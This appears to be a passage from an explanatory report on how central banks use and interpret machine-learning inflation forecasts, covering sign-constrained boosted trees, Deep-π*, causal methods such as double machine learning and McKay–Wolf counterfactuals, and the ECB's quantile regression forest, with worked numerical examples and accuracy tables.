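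The sign constraints also leave the split between demand and supply partly undetermined. Suppose a one-standard-deviation rise in industrial production adds 0.3 points to the forecast through the demand block and subtracts 0.1 through the supply block. A model that adds 0.5 and subtracts 0.3 satisfies the same constraints and makes the same forecast every month, so inflation data cannot show which split is right.

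The choice depends instead on the training method. The algorithm adds a tree only to reduce the remaining error and keeps just 2% of each tree's correction, so large effects that cancel out are unlikely to build up. But the result depends on the order of training. When Buckmann and colleagues trained the trend block first, its contribution rose substantially and those of demand and supply shrank. When they trained the global blocks first, the domestic ones contributed less. The contributions rose and fell at similar times in each version, so a committee can have more confidence in their timing than in their size.

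### Signs as assumptions

Buckmann and colleagues also estimated a version without the sign constraints, with all the activity indicators in one block and all the cost indicators in another. In this version, the activity block moved slowly and did not capture the fall in demand during the 2007–08 financial crisis. They conclude that the constraints are crucial for meaningfully separating demand from supply.

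This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Under the constraints, a collapse in activity can lower the forecast through the demand block but not raise it, so the negative demand contribution in 2008 largely reflects what the economists built in. The version without sign constraints may still have missed a real effect.

The other results are findings because the constraints did not determine them in advance. A sign constraint still allows a variable to have no effect, and wage growth, which was unconstrained, had only a weak link with inflation. The constraints also do not determine the shape of a curve. In the demand block, the labour-market indicators added almost nothing to inflation at normal values but 0.2–0.5 points each at the extreme values of 2022. Household expectations had little effect below 4% and a growing one above it.

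The distinction between assumed and estimated results matters most for the interest rate. In an extended version of their model, Buckmann and colleagues add surprise changes in British monetary policy and require that an unexpectedly high rate, or an unexpectedly high path for future rates, never raises predicted inflation. In the resulting estimates, looser policy than expected added modestly to inflation after the financial crisis and again in late 2022 and early 2023. The direction of that effect is not evidence that monetary policy works, because the constraint ruled out the opposite result.

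A sign constraint can also hide a warning. In the made-up economy with one interest rate, the forecaster's line had a slope of +0.30, while the true effect was −0.5. If the forecaster forbids a positive slope, the best remaining line is flat. Its slope of 0 is still wrong, and the variance of the forecast errors rises from 0.20 to 0.31. The price puzzle also disappears, so the results no longer give anyone a reason to ask what information the model lacks.

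Policy surprises should be less prone to this problem than the interest rate itself, because they exclude the bank's predictable response to the economy. But the Australian economists still found the price puzzle when they used surprises. A model with sign constraints should therefore come with the unconstrained estimates, so that staff can see where the data don't fit the theory.

### What structure does to accuracy

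Buckmann and colleagues compared their model with less restricted ones in forecasts from 2000 to 2024. The table gives each model's root mean squared error divided by that of an autoregression with two lags, so lower is better.

| Model | 1 month, 2000–19 | 1 month, 2020–24 | 12 months, 2000–19 | 12 months, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks and signs | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Blocks without signs | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
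| Boosted trees, no structure | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Lasso | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

One month ahead, structure made little difference before 2020 and helped slightly afterwards. Twelve months ahead, the full structure raised the error by about 7% relative to unstructured boosted trees before 2020 and lowered it by about 7% afterwards. Blocks without signs stayed close to the unstructured trees in both periods, which suggests that the signs caused most of both the increase and the decrease.

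The pattern was stronger in forecasts of inflation over a whole year. Before 2020, the model with blocks and signs was 12% less accurate than the autoregression, while unstructured boosted trees were 6% more accurate. From 2020, the structured model was 28% more accurate than the autoregression, and the unstructured trees were 17% more accurate.

The gains after 2020 come from a single surge in inflation. The economists chose the blocks, signs and indicators after the surge, when they already knew that supply chains and tight labour markets had mattered. This objection applies less to the losses before 2020. The test also ignores data revisions and publication delays, although it does so for every model in the table.

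How well the neural Phillips curve forecasts relative to other models depends on whether 2020 is included. Buckmann and Potjagailo report that it was competitive with a random forest and a linear Phillips curve before the pandemic and better than every benchmark afterwards. But with 2020 included, it did worse than an autoregression, as the earlier comparison of models' use of history showed.

Results from finance are more favourable. Buckmann and Potjagailo cite studies in which sign constraints improved forecasts of stock returns and oil prices. Overall, the evidence supports Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate, but it does not show that imposing structure never reduces accuracy. Correct restrictions help most when data are scarce, while incorrect ones make forecasts worse however much data there is.

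### A network inside a trend equation

Montes-Galdón puts the economic structure in a different place in Deep-π*, his model of US trend inflation. All 122 indicators enter one network without blocks or signs, but the network's output feeds into two simple equations:

πₜ = φ₁πₜ₋₁ + … + φ₁₂πₜ₋₁₂ + (1 − φ₁ − … − φ₁₂)π*ₜ + error

π*ₜ = 0.995π*ₜ₋₁ + 0.005τₜ

Here π is monthly inflation at an annual rate, π* is the trend and τ is the network's output. Inflation drifts back to the trend, and each month the trend moves 0.5% of the way towards τ. For the trend to rise by 0.25 points in one month, τ must be 50 points above it. A cap on τ limits the trend's movement to about 0.8 points a month, so a few extreme months cannot move it far.

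In the standard trend model, which Stock and Watson proposed in 2007, unpredictable shocks move the trend, so a policymaker who asks why it rose can learn only that there was a shock. In Deep-π*, the trend has no shock of its own, so every movement in it comes from the indicators.

Attribution still takes Shapley values, because the indicators interact inside the network. Montes-Galdón calculates them for nine groups of indicators each month. The trend is a weighted average of past values of τ, so a group's contribution to the trend is the same weighted average of its contributions to τ:

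contribution to π*ₜ = 0.005 × Σ 0.995ᵗ⁻ˢ × (Shapley value in month s)

A group that pushes τ up for one month therefore adds little, while one that does so for a year builds up a large contribution.

His two versions of the trend, one for current inflation and one that looks ahead, come from training the network to minimise different losses:

Current trend: −(1/T) Σₜ log p(rₜ)

Forward-looking trend: −(1/N) Σₜ Σₕ log p(rₜ,ₜ₊ₕ)

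In the current trend's loss, rₜ is the gap between inflation in month t and the model's fit for that month, and T is the number of months. In the forward-looking trend's loss, rₜ,ₜ₊ₕ is the error of a forecast made in month t for h months later, where h runs from 1 to 12, and N is the number of such forecasts. The function p is a fat-tailed probability density, which keeps a few extreme months from dominating the estimates.

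As noted earlier, employment accounts for 41–52% of the current trend's rise after the pandemic, but the two network designs differ on how unemployment and benefit claims contribute within that group. These indicators subtract 0.26 points from the rise in the design that reads each month separately and add 1.39 points in the one that averages over recent months. The estimates also vary with the random starting weights. Each figure is an average over five networks, and in the design that reads each month separately, employment's contribution ranges from 1.5 to 2.8 points across the five.

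### Against simpler forecasts

Montes-Galdón re-estimated the model every month from December 2020 to November 2023, using data only up to that month but including later revisions. For average inflation over the next year, the errors of both trends were 15–18% smaller than those of the standard trend model. They were 4–7% larger than those of an autoregression with twelve lags, a statistically insignificant difference. The model also did about as well as the autoregression one month ahead.

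Professional forecasters did much worse than the two networks as inflation rose. In early 2021 they expected inflation of 2.2% over the next year, while the forward-looking trend pointed to 3.8% or 3.9%, depending on the network. Actual inflation was 7.3%. By the third quarter, the forecasters expected 2.8% and the networks forecast 7.5% and 6.8%. Actual inflation was 8.1%.

The forecasters did better once inflation turned. The table gives root mean squared errors, in percentage points, for forecasts made alongside twelve quarterly surveys.

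| Forecast | Early 2021 to mid-2022 | Mid-2022 to late 2023 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters | 4.29 | 0.51 | 3.05 |
| Forward-looking trend, network that reads each month separately | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Forward-looking trend, network that averages over recent months | 2.15 | 2.13 | 2.14 |
| Autoregression | 2.47 | 1.69 | 2.12 |
| Standard trend model | 2.82 | 2.53 | 2.68 |

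An equation that uses only past inflation did as well over the whole period as Deep-π*, a network with almost 10,000 parameters. The advantages of Deep-π* are therefore its somewhat better forecasts of the range of outcomes and the information it adds to the forecast, mainly the attribution to groups of indicators.

Part of the network's complexity may also be unnecessary. Montes-Galdón tried a linear version, in which τ is a capped weighted sum of the indicators. Its forward-looking trend predicted average inflation over the next year as accurately as the network's, although its current trend did worse. But the linear trends were more than twice as volatile from month to month, and their explanations were less plausible. In a 6.1-point rise in the forward-looking trend, for example, housing contributed −3.7 points and employment 4.4.

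### Explanations that change

As shown earlier, the two network designs attribute the forward-looking trend's rise after the pandemic to different groups of indicators. Their forecast accuracy does not settle which attribution is right. In the versions with time-varying volatility, which Montes-Galdón uses for his main results, neither design is significantly more accurate at the 5% level. With constant volatility, the network that processes each month separately had significantly smaller errors over twelve months, by about 5%. But the test has only 36 overlapping forecasts, so it is weak evidence for choosing one explanation over the other.

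The explanation of a single month also changed as new data arrived. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the forward-looking trend rose between January 2019 and June 2022, when annual inflation peaked, and how much of the rise came from employment.

| Network | Measure | Estimated with data to June 2022 | Estimated with data to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each month separately | Total rise | 8.56 | 1.32 |
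| Reads each month separately | Employment | 5.55 | 1.66 |
| Averages over recent months | Total rise | 8.91 | 1.91 |
| Averages over recent months | Employment | 5.03 | −0.27 |

In June 2022, staff would have told a committee that the labour market accounted for more than half of a very large rise in trend inflation. With later data, the rise is much smaller, and in one network employment slightly reduces it. The full-sample estimates also place the peak of the forward-looking trend in March 2021, more than a year before inflation peaked. That early signal is partly hindsight, because the network was trained on data from the months that followed. In the month-by-month estimates, the trend peaked in June 2022, at the same time as inflation.

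Montes-Galdón attributes the revision to later data. In 2021, the labour market tightened before inflation rose, so the network learned to treat tightening as a sign of higher inflation. Inflation then fell while the labour market was still tight, so later estimates gave employment less weight. He mentions easing supply bottlenecks and tighter monetary policy as possible reasons for the fall, but the model cannot distinguish between their effects.

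If supply bottlenecks raised inflation in 2021 and then eased, the network's lower weight on employment is correct. But if the Federal Reserve's rate rises brought inflation down, then without a Fed response a tight labour market may still be as inflationary as it seemed in 2021. A committee that relied on the lower weight would then underestimate the risk of leaving rates alone.

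## Using black-box forecasts to compare policies

A rate-setting committee's staff can alter the interest rate in any forecasting model's inputs and get a new forecast in seconds, but the difference between the forecasts is seldom the effect of changing the rate. To estimate that effect, they need causal evidence from outside the model. With that evidence, they can sometimes compare policies even when the forecast comes from a black box.

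### Changing an input and rereading the forecast

In the made-up economy, a one-point rate rise actually lowers inflation by 0.5 points. If staff use the model that also includes the noisy indicator of price pressure, and raise the rate by one point without changing the indicator, forecast inflation falls by only 0.06 points. If they also raise the indicator by 0.8 points, because it was usually that much higher when the rate was a point higher, forecast inflation rises by 0.30 points.

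A model with the right coefficients can mislead too, because a policy also changes other inputs. Suppose a one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.3 points directly and raises unemployment by 0.4 points, and each point of unemployment lowers inflation by 0.5 points. The total effect on inflation is −0.5 points, but staff who change only the interest rate in the model will get −0.3.

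In a typical exercise, *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors* (2025) varies the excess bond premium, the part of companies' borrowing costs that default risk does not explain, and holds all other inputs at their medians. Predicted US output and investment fall as the premium rises, and fall faster when it is already high. The curves describe the model well, but crisis-level premiums have rarely occurred in an otherwise average economy.

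A conditional forecast lets the other variables move. Staff fix a path for one variable, and the model predicts the rest given that path. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer (2025), in *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models*, adapted this old technique to black-box models, using sums of regression trees that predict about 25 quarterly series from their past values. The computer simulates one quarter at a time. It forecasts every variable, sets the chosen one to its assumed value and adjusts each of the others:

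adjusted forecast = forecast + (covariance of the two forecast errors / variance of the chosen variable's error) × (assumed value − its forecast)

The adjusted values, plus random errors, become inputs for the next quarter. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range of outcomes. Staff can also require the chosen variable to stay within a range instead of following an exact path. The method ignores assumptions about later quarters when it simulates earlier ones, but in tests on artificial data this mattered only when the variables were very persistent.

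Suppose the model forecasts an interest rate of 2.5% and the scenario sets it at 3.0%. If unemployment has typically been 0.2 points below forecast for each point the rate was above its forecast, the simulation lowers its unemployment forecast by 0.1 points. This is a sensible prediction for someone who has just learned that the rate will be 3.0%, since central banks tend to tighten when the economy is stronger than expected. But the committee would be wrong to conclude that choosing 3.0% reduces unemployment. Conditional forecasts are better suited to stress tests, where supervisors want a coherent recession scenario and don't need to know what caused the recession. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer apply theirs to the Federal Reserve's stress-test assumptions.

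### Causal Shapley values and constrained counterfactuals

Causal Shapley values fill in missing inputs with the values they would take if somebody set the known inputs by intervention. The prediction for a set S of known inputs is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to an observation. Staff must supply a causal graph, a diagram of which inputs affect which others. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, give the example of a tax cut that raises disposable income, which in turn raises consumer spending.

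Suppose a model predicts spending from income alone, and a tax cut caused the whole rise in income. The marginal method, which draws missing values from each input's history, gives income all the credit. Causal Shapley values average over the orders in which the inputs can be added. The tax cut gets all the credit when it is added before income and none when it is added after, so it gets half on average. Asymmetric Shapley values use only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so the tax cut gets all the credit.

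The graph describes links between the inputs but does not correct the model's coefficients. In the model with two inputs, price pressure drives both the interest rate and the indicator, and neither affects the other. Even with this correct graph, the causal Shapley value of a one-point higher rate is −0.06, because the model omits part of the price pressure.

Another tool, the counterfactual explanation, identifies the smallest change in the inputs that would change the prediction. A rejected borrower might learn that an extra $5,000 of income would have been enough for approval. García-García and colleagues warn that the method can return absurd economies, such as one with sustained high inflation, zero interest rates and zero unemployment. They favour constraints that keep the inputs consistent with historical correlations or with economic structure.

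Historical correlations alone are not enough for policy. Suppose an official uses the forecaster's line, with its slope of +0.30, to find a rate that lowers the inflation forecast by half a point. The official would cut the rate by 1.7 points. That is only one and a half standard deviations from the usual rate, so the constraint would allow it, but the cut would raise inflation by 0.8 points.

### Supplying the cause from outside

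Regressing inflation on the surprise u gives −0.5 because u is unrelated to price pressure. Economists do not observe u, but they can approximate it by measuring how much market interest rates move around a central bank's announcements. Buckmann and Potjagailo point out that a machine-learning model can use such a series as another predictor. The difference between a forecast with the surprise and one without it then estimates a causal effect, provided the surprise is unrelated to everything else that affects the outcome.

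Pfarrhofer and Stelzer (2026), in *Are there asymmetries in euro area monetary policy transmission?*, do this with monthly and quarterly data for 1999–2024. They measure changes in market rates around the European Central Bank's policy meetings and its leaders' speeches. A surprise tightening should lower share prices, so if rates and share prices rise together, investors have probably learned good news about the economy. The researchers remove that component. One standard deviation of the resulting series corresponds to about three basis points (0.03 percentage points) in short-term market rates.

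The model has two sets of regression trees for each of 14 variables. One set predicts the variable from the past year of data and the other from the current surprise, without assuming that a tightening and an easing have equal and opposite effects. To trace the effects of a surprise over two years, the researchers simulate the economy with and without it, using the same random errors both times, and average the differences over many starting points.

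The table shows estimated effects in the month of the surprise, as 68% ranges per standard deviation of tightening. For easing surprises, a positive number means the variable falls.

| Variable | Straight line through all surprises | Easing surprises | Tightening surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk premium on corporate bonds, basis points | 3.6 to 11.6 | −15.1 to 1.9 | 14.5 to 33.0 |
| Euro-area share prices, % | −0.63 to −0.02 | −0.01 to 1.19 | −2.12 to −0.66 |
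| Three-month interest rate, basis points | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 2.1 | −0.9 to 0.2 |

A linear model would give the estimates in the first column, which understate the effect of a tightening on the price of risk and overstate the effect of an easing. Over the next two years, a one-standard-deviation tightening lowers output by about 0.17% at its peak and prices by about 0.04%, both with wide ranges. Easings have mostly insignificant effects. The three-month rate does not clearly rise after a tightening, so it is unclear what these estimates imply about an ordinary rate rise.

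The flexible model is weakest for large surprises. Only 16 of the 300 months have surprises beyond two standard deviations, and only six, five of them easings, go beyond three. After a three-standard-deviation easing, share prices appear to fall by about 2.7%. The trees average over the large easings, which include September 2001 and October 2008, when markets fell for other reasons. An unexpected quarter-point rate rise would be about eight standard deviations, far outside the data the model learned from.

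*Impulse response estimation via flexible local projections* (2022) used the same kind of trees on US data and found that larger financial shocks that raise borrowing costs do disproportionately more damage. A few crises may account for this result too. Goulet Coulombe and Klieber traced similar asymmetries in tree-based estimates to a handful of episodes of financial distress.

### Leaving the control variables to machine learning

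Economists without a series of surprises can try to reconstruct u by removing from the interest rate everything the bank was reacting to. For this they need control variables, indicators that may have influenced both the bank's decision and later inflation. Nobody has to interpret the coefficients on the controls, so a black box can handle them. The usual set-up is

inflation = θ × interest rate + g(controls) + error

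interest rate = m(controls) + u

where θ is the effect of policy, and g and m can be as complicated as the data require. *Localized Neural Network Modelling of Time Series* (2023) uses a similar design for US monetary policy, with one coefficient for the unanticipated part of policy and a flexible function for the lagged economic data.

Double selection, which uses the lasso, has three steps:

1. Fit a lasso that predicts the interest rate from the controls.
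2. Fit another lasso that predicts inflation from the controls, leaving out the interest rate.
3. Run an ordinary regression of inflation on the interest rate and every control that either lasso kept.

The interest-rate lasso can keep controls that the inflation lasso would drop. For example, the inflation lasso drops price pressure if the bank fully offsets it by setting r = 2s + u. Without that control, the regression would estimate the interest rate's effect on inflation as −0.03 instead of −0.5. The interest-rate lasso keeps price pressure because it strongly predicts the interest rate.

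Double/debiased machine learning works with any prediction method, including forests and neural networks:

1. Divide the data into, say, five parts and set one aside.
2. On the other four, train one model to predict the interest rate from the controls and another to predict inflation from them.
3. In the part set aside, subtract the predictions from the actual values.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn, then regress what is left of inflation on what is left of the interest rate.

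If the controls fully capture price pressure, subtracting the predictions leaves u in the interest rate and −0.5u in inflation, so the slope is −0.5. Subtracting the prediction from inflation alone would give a slope of −0.10, because most of the movement in the interest rate would still reflect price pressure. Making predictions only for data the models were not trained on prevents a flexible model from memorising u and subtracting that as well.

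The method is "debiased" because small mistakes in the two predictions are multiplied together. If each model misses 10% of every movement in price pressure, only 1% of the variance in those movements remains in the data. The table shows the estimate for different amounts of remaining variance.

| Share of the variance of price pressure that both models miss | Estimated effect of a one-point rate rise |
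|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 |
| 1% | −0.46 |
| 5% | −0.33 |
| 10% | −0.21 |
| 20% | −0.06 |
| 100% | +0.30 |

The bias is still large at 5%, because the bank's surprises are small compared with its reactions to price pressure.

Both methods assume that the controls include everything important that the bank was reacting to, and more computing cannot guarantee this. Staff must measure the controls before the rate decision, since a control such as next year's unemployment would absorb part of the effect. The controls must also leave some movement in the interest rate unexplained. Prediction errors must shrink quickly as the sample grows, which for double selection usually means that only a few controls matter much. Because neighbouring months resemble each other, each part of a monthly sample should be a block of consecutive months, preferably with a gap around it.

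Short samples make these conditions hard to meet. Suppose price pressure consists of one energy-cost index, which accounts for 80% of its variance, and 40 minor indicators that share the other 20%. Another 89 indicators are irrelevant, and there are 300 months of data. Each minor indicator has a coefficient of about 0.07 in the interest-rate equation, with a standard error of about 0.04. To exclude the irrelevant indicators, the lasso must drop those with coefficients below roughly three standard errors, or 0.12, which also removes most of the minor ones. If both lassos drop all 40, the estimated effect is −0.06. If they keep eight, it is −0.11. The lasso would select nearly all the minor indicators with 3,000 months (250 years) of data.

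An ordinary least squares regression on all 130 indicators would have no such bias, and its standard error would be only about a quarter larger than if the economist had known which 41 to include. Kolesár and colleagues recommend this method in most such cases.

### Adding estimated policy effects to a forecast

Another approach uses one model to forecast the economy under current policy and a separate study of policy surprises to estimate the effects of changing the interest rate. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us about Policy Counterfactuals?*, proved that, under certain conditions, the estimated effects of surprises are enough to work out how the economy would respond to a disturbance under a different interest-rate rule. Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, show how to apply this result to forecasts for a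 particular episode.

The proof assumes that households and firms care only about the path of interest rates they expect, not about why the bank chose it. If so, surprises announced today that create the same expected path as a new rule will have the same effects as the rule.

A two-year example shows the calculation. All figures are in percentage points from their usual levels. The bank currently sets its rate at half of inflation, and the committee wants to know what would happen if the rate matched inflation instead.

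| | Rate, year 1 | Rate, year 2 | Inflation, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast under the current rule | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Effect of a one-point rise in year 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Effect of a one-point rise in year 2, announced in year 1 | 0 | +1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Outcome under the new rule | 1.68 | 0.76 | 1.68 | 0.76 |

Let a be the extra rate rise in year 1 and b the one in year 2. The new rule requires the rate to equal inflation in both years:

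1 + a = 2 − 0.4a − 0.2b

0.5 + b = 1 − 0.2a − 0.4b

The solution is a = 0.68 and b = 0.26, which gives the last row. The first row could come from a neural network, since the calculation uses only its four numbers.

An older method, by Sims and Tao Zha, uses a new surprise each year, so firms in year 1 do not know that the rate will also be higher in year 2. Inflation in year 1 is then 1.71 instead of 1.68. The gap widens when future rates matter more for today's decisions. A run of surprises in the same direction also makes the Lucas critique apply again, as *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) points out. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) makes a similar point about persistent interventions, and suggests treating the whole path as an announcement on the first day, as McKay and Wolf do.

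Barnichon and Mesters (2023), in *A Sufficient Statistics Approach for Macro Policy*, use the same two ingredients to judge a single decision. They start from a loss that grows with the square of each gap between an outcome and its target. The best adjustment to the proposed policy is

δ = −(R′WR)⁻¹R′WY

where Y lists the forecast gaps under the proposal, R lists the effects of a one-point rate rise on them, and W contains the weights on the different goals. If δ is zero, the proposal is already the best available.

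Suppose a one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points and raises unemployment by 0.3, and the committee weights both goals equally. The forecast puts inflation one point above target. If it also puts unemployment half a point below its sustainable level, δ = (0.5 + 0.15)/0.34, so the committee should add 1.9 points to the proposed rate. If unemployment is half a point above that level, the committee should add 1.0. The first forecast looks like a demand shock and the second like an energy shock, but the committee doesn't have to classify them, because the cause matters only through its effect on the inflation and unemployment forecasts.

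The working-paper version, *A Sufficient Statistics Approach for Macro Policy Evaluation* (Barnichon and Mesters, 2022), applies the formula to the Fed's own forecasts and to estimates based on market surprises. Since 1990, the recommended adjustment to the current rate has averaged only a quarter of a percentage point in size. But it finds that the Fed should have cut faster in early 2008, and that during the Great Recession its rate was about one percentage point too high because it could not go below zero.

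The recommended policy change is also smaller when the effect of policy is uncertain. Suppose inflation is the only goal and is one point too high. If a one-point rate rise lowers inflation by exactly 0.5 points, the recommended rise is two points. If that estimate has a standard error of 0.25, the recommended rise is 1.6 points. Barnichon and Mesters have since applied these methods to the ECB's record for 1999–2023, in *Policy evaluation with sufficient macro statistics* (2026).

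### How opaque the forecast can be

Neither result requires anyone to understand how the forecast was produced. Barnichon and Mesters allow forecasts that combine several imperfect models with judgement. The forecast must, however, come close to the best possible one given everything that has happened so far, because any error carries over into the policy advice. If inflation is the only goal and the policy rate's effect on it is −0.5, a forecast that is half a point too high makes the recommended rate a full point too high.

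Caravello and colleagues used an artificial economy with seven kinds of shock to test how much information the forecast needs. They assumed that the researcher knew the true effects of policy. Forecasts based only on past output, inflation and interest rates had error variances at most about 10% larger than forecasts based on full information, and the predicted effects of a new rule were almost indistinguishable from the true ones. A central bank therefore has little reason to choose a black box for this purpose unless it forecasts considerably better than a small vector autoregression.

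Staff must also know which interest-rate path the forecast assumes. A network that predicts only inflation implicitly assumes that the bank will behave as it did in the training data, and it doesn't provide the first row of the table for the interest rate. Staff can fill in that row by forecasting the rate from the same data. Using market expectations instead can cause errors, because investors have recently expected looser policy than the Bank of England delivered, as Coroneo notes. If the forecast assumes a rate half a point below the one the committee is proposing, it overstates inflation under the proposal by 0.25 points, and the formula recommends half a point too much tightening.

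McKay and Wolf's proof assumes that policy works only through the expected path of rates, so it fails if the public also treats a rate decision as news about what the central bank knows. It also assumes that the effects of policy are the same for large and small changes, for rises and cuts, and in booms and slumps. McKay and Wolf therefore recommend the method for comparing ways of stabilising the economy, but not for assessing a change in the inflation target.

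This assumption is hard to reconcile with using a black box, because an economy nonlinear enough to need one may not respond linearly to policy. In the euro-area estimates, tightenings matter and easings barely do, which suggests a nonlinear response. Barnichon and Mesters show that their formula still works if the effects of policy depend on the state of the economy, but staff then need to estimate those effects separately for each state, using even fewer surprises.

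The available evidence on policy effects also covers mostly short-lived rate changes. McKay and Wolf used two series of US interest-rate surprises, one with brief effects on the rate and one with more gradual effects. By combining them, they closely approximated several alternative rules, but not a fixed interest rate. Caravello and colleagues use structural models to extend the estimates to longer-lasting changes. The extension hardly mattered for a question about the Great Recession but was decisive for the inflation that began in 2021, when the forecast showed a persistent rise. In standard models, a promise of higher future rates would have lowered inflation without reducing output much in the short run. In models where firms pay less attention to the distant future, the same promise had little effect. Both kinds of model fitted the evidence on short-lived rate changes, and both started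 from the same forecast.

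## How central banks use and explain machine-learning forecasts

Since the end of 2022, staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) have used a random forest, a type of machine-learning model, to help prepare monetary policy decisions. They use it only to estimate how far inflation might stray from the baseline projection over the next few months, while more traditional models produce the projection and the scenarios. At other central banks, most published examples are research papers, which readers can mistake for policy tools.

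### How the ECB's forest produces a range

The ECB's model is a quantile regression forest, which predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single number. In *Density forecasts of inflation*, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes built it from 60 monthly indicators of inflation expectations, cost pressures, economic activity and financial conditions. It has 500 trees, trained on data from December 1991 onwards, and each leaf contains at least ten monthly observations. Separate forests forecast inflation three, six, nine and twelve months ahead.

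The forest's weights on past months double as probabilities of the inflation that followed them. Suppose the weights are:

| Inflation that followed | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2.0% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2.2% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2.4% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2.8% | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 3.4% | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The ECB reports the range between the 16th and 84th percentiles. The cumulative probability reaches 0.16 at 2.0% and 0.84 at 2.8%, so the range is 2.0–2.8%. If the model is right, inflation should be within such a range about two-thirds of the time.

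ECB staff then compare the range with the baseline projection. A projection of 2.0% would be at the bottom of the range, with 70% of the weight on higher outcomes, and they would report an "upside risk". A projection of 2.3% would be near the middle and cause no concern. The forest does not change the projection, so staff still have to decide whether to revise it or to leave it and warn the Governing Council, the ECB's rate-setting body.

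This forest, like an ordinary one, cannot predict inflation above the highest level in its data, which is a drawback in a tool meant to measure risk. Lenza and colleagues found that both the forest and their linear benchmark struggled with the surge after the pandemic. The forest's data now include that surge, which should help if inflation returns to similar levels but not if it goes higher.

### How accurate the forest is

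Lenza and colleagues compared the forest's median forecast with the published staff projections from 2002 to 2022. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points.

| Months ahead | Headline: forest | Headline: staff | Core: forest | Core: staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 1.97 | 1.65 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

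The forest predicted core inflation as well as the staff did up to six months ahead, but a year ahead the staff's errors were about 17% smaller. Unlike the forest, the staff could allow for announced tax changes and the invasion of Ukraine. However, the forest used revised data that nobody had when the staff made their forecasts.

The forest also performed only about as well as an average of 500 small linear vector autoregressions. It was slightly better for core inflation and worse for headline inflation beyond six months. Lenza and colleagues therefore recommend it as a complement to the existing models.

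They also found that the forest and the staff projections tended to depart from the linear benchmark in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.3–0.4. Since almost all the staff's models are linear, they infer that staff judgement adds some nonlinearity. If so, the forest partly does what experienced economists were already doing through judgement. That judgement is opaque too, and nobody can rerun it with wages set to normal to see how the forecast changes. *Beyond the numbers* notes that central banks' estimates of uncertainty are rarely purely model-based, so the fair comparison for the forest is often with human judgement.

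### What the forest showed in 2025

*Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*, an ECB blog post (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026), compares the forest with the staff projections for core inflation in each quarter of 2025. Staff ran the forest several times for each quarter. For the first quarter, they ran it on 17 October 2024, 29 November 2024 and 28 January 2025, and the range generally narrowed as new data arrived.

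For the second and fourth quarters, the range lay mostly or entirely above the staff projection, and core inflation was 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. In the other two quarters, the projection was closer to the middle of the range and to the outcome.

This record is good but short. A miss of 0.2 points equals the typical three-month error of both the forest and the staff in the earlier test. Each staff projection dates from around the middle of the forest's runs, so the last run had up to two months more data than the staff. Two of the blog's four authors helped to build the model. A model with no skill that pointed upwards twice would be right both times about a quarter of the time.

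Arce and colleagues name wages and firms' selling price expectations as the key forces behind the 2025 revisions to the core inflation projections. Lenza and colleagues measure such contributions with Shapley values. They find that most important indicators have a roughly linear relation with inflation, except inflation expectations, whose effect depends on conditions.

Staff can use these drivers of the forecast to decide which data releases to watch. The blog post makes a stronger claim, that the forest explains how inflation evolves from its "core determinants". But much of the growth in euro-area wages in 2022–25 was workers catching up with earlier price rises. The forest would attribute to wages inflation that an energy shock had started, and a committee deciding whether to raise rates would want to know about the shock.

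Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, presented the forest's risk analysis in a public speech in February 2024, but Arce and colleagues do not link any particular rate decision to the analysis.

### The models that carry the projections

In *ECB macroeconometric models for forecasting and policy analysis*, Ciccarelli, Darracq Pariès and Priftis divide the bank's models into main models, which staff use consistently from one projection round to the next, and satellite models, which answer narrower questions and would include the forest.

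| Model | What it contains | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| ECB-BASE | Semi-structural equations for spending, jobs, wages, prices, trade and finance | Projections and scenarios |
| NAWM II | Structural model in which households and firms plan ahead and banks' capital limits their lending | Interpreting projections, analysing policies such as bond purchases |
| Bayesian vector autoregressions | Statistical links between a set of series | Short-term forecasts, cross-checks |
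| Quantile regression forest | 500 trees on 60 indicators | Short-term inflation forecasts, risks around the baseline |

In each round, staff start from the previous baseline projection. They use the models to simulate the effect of new assumptions about variables such as oil prices and exchange rates, then add recent data and any change in long-run trends. They apply judgement at every step, and may decide, for example, that a jump in one month's prices is a statistical quirk that should not affect next year's forecast.

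The forest could not take over partly because it predicts only one inflation series, a limitation that has little to do with opacity. Ciccarelli and colleagues explain that a central bank's models must be able to "fill in the forecast tables". The projections cover consumption, investment, employment, trade and prices, for the euro area and for each country, and the numbers have to add up.

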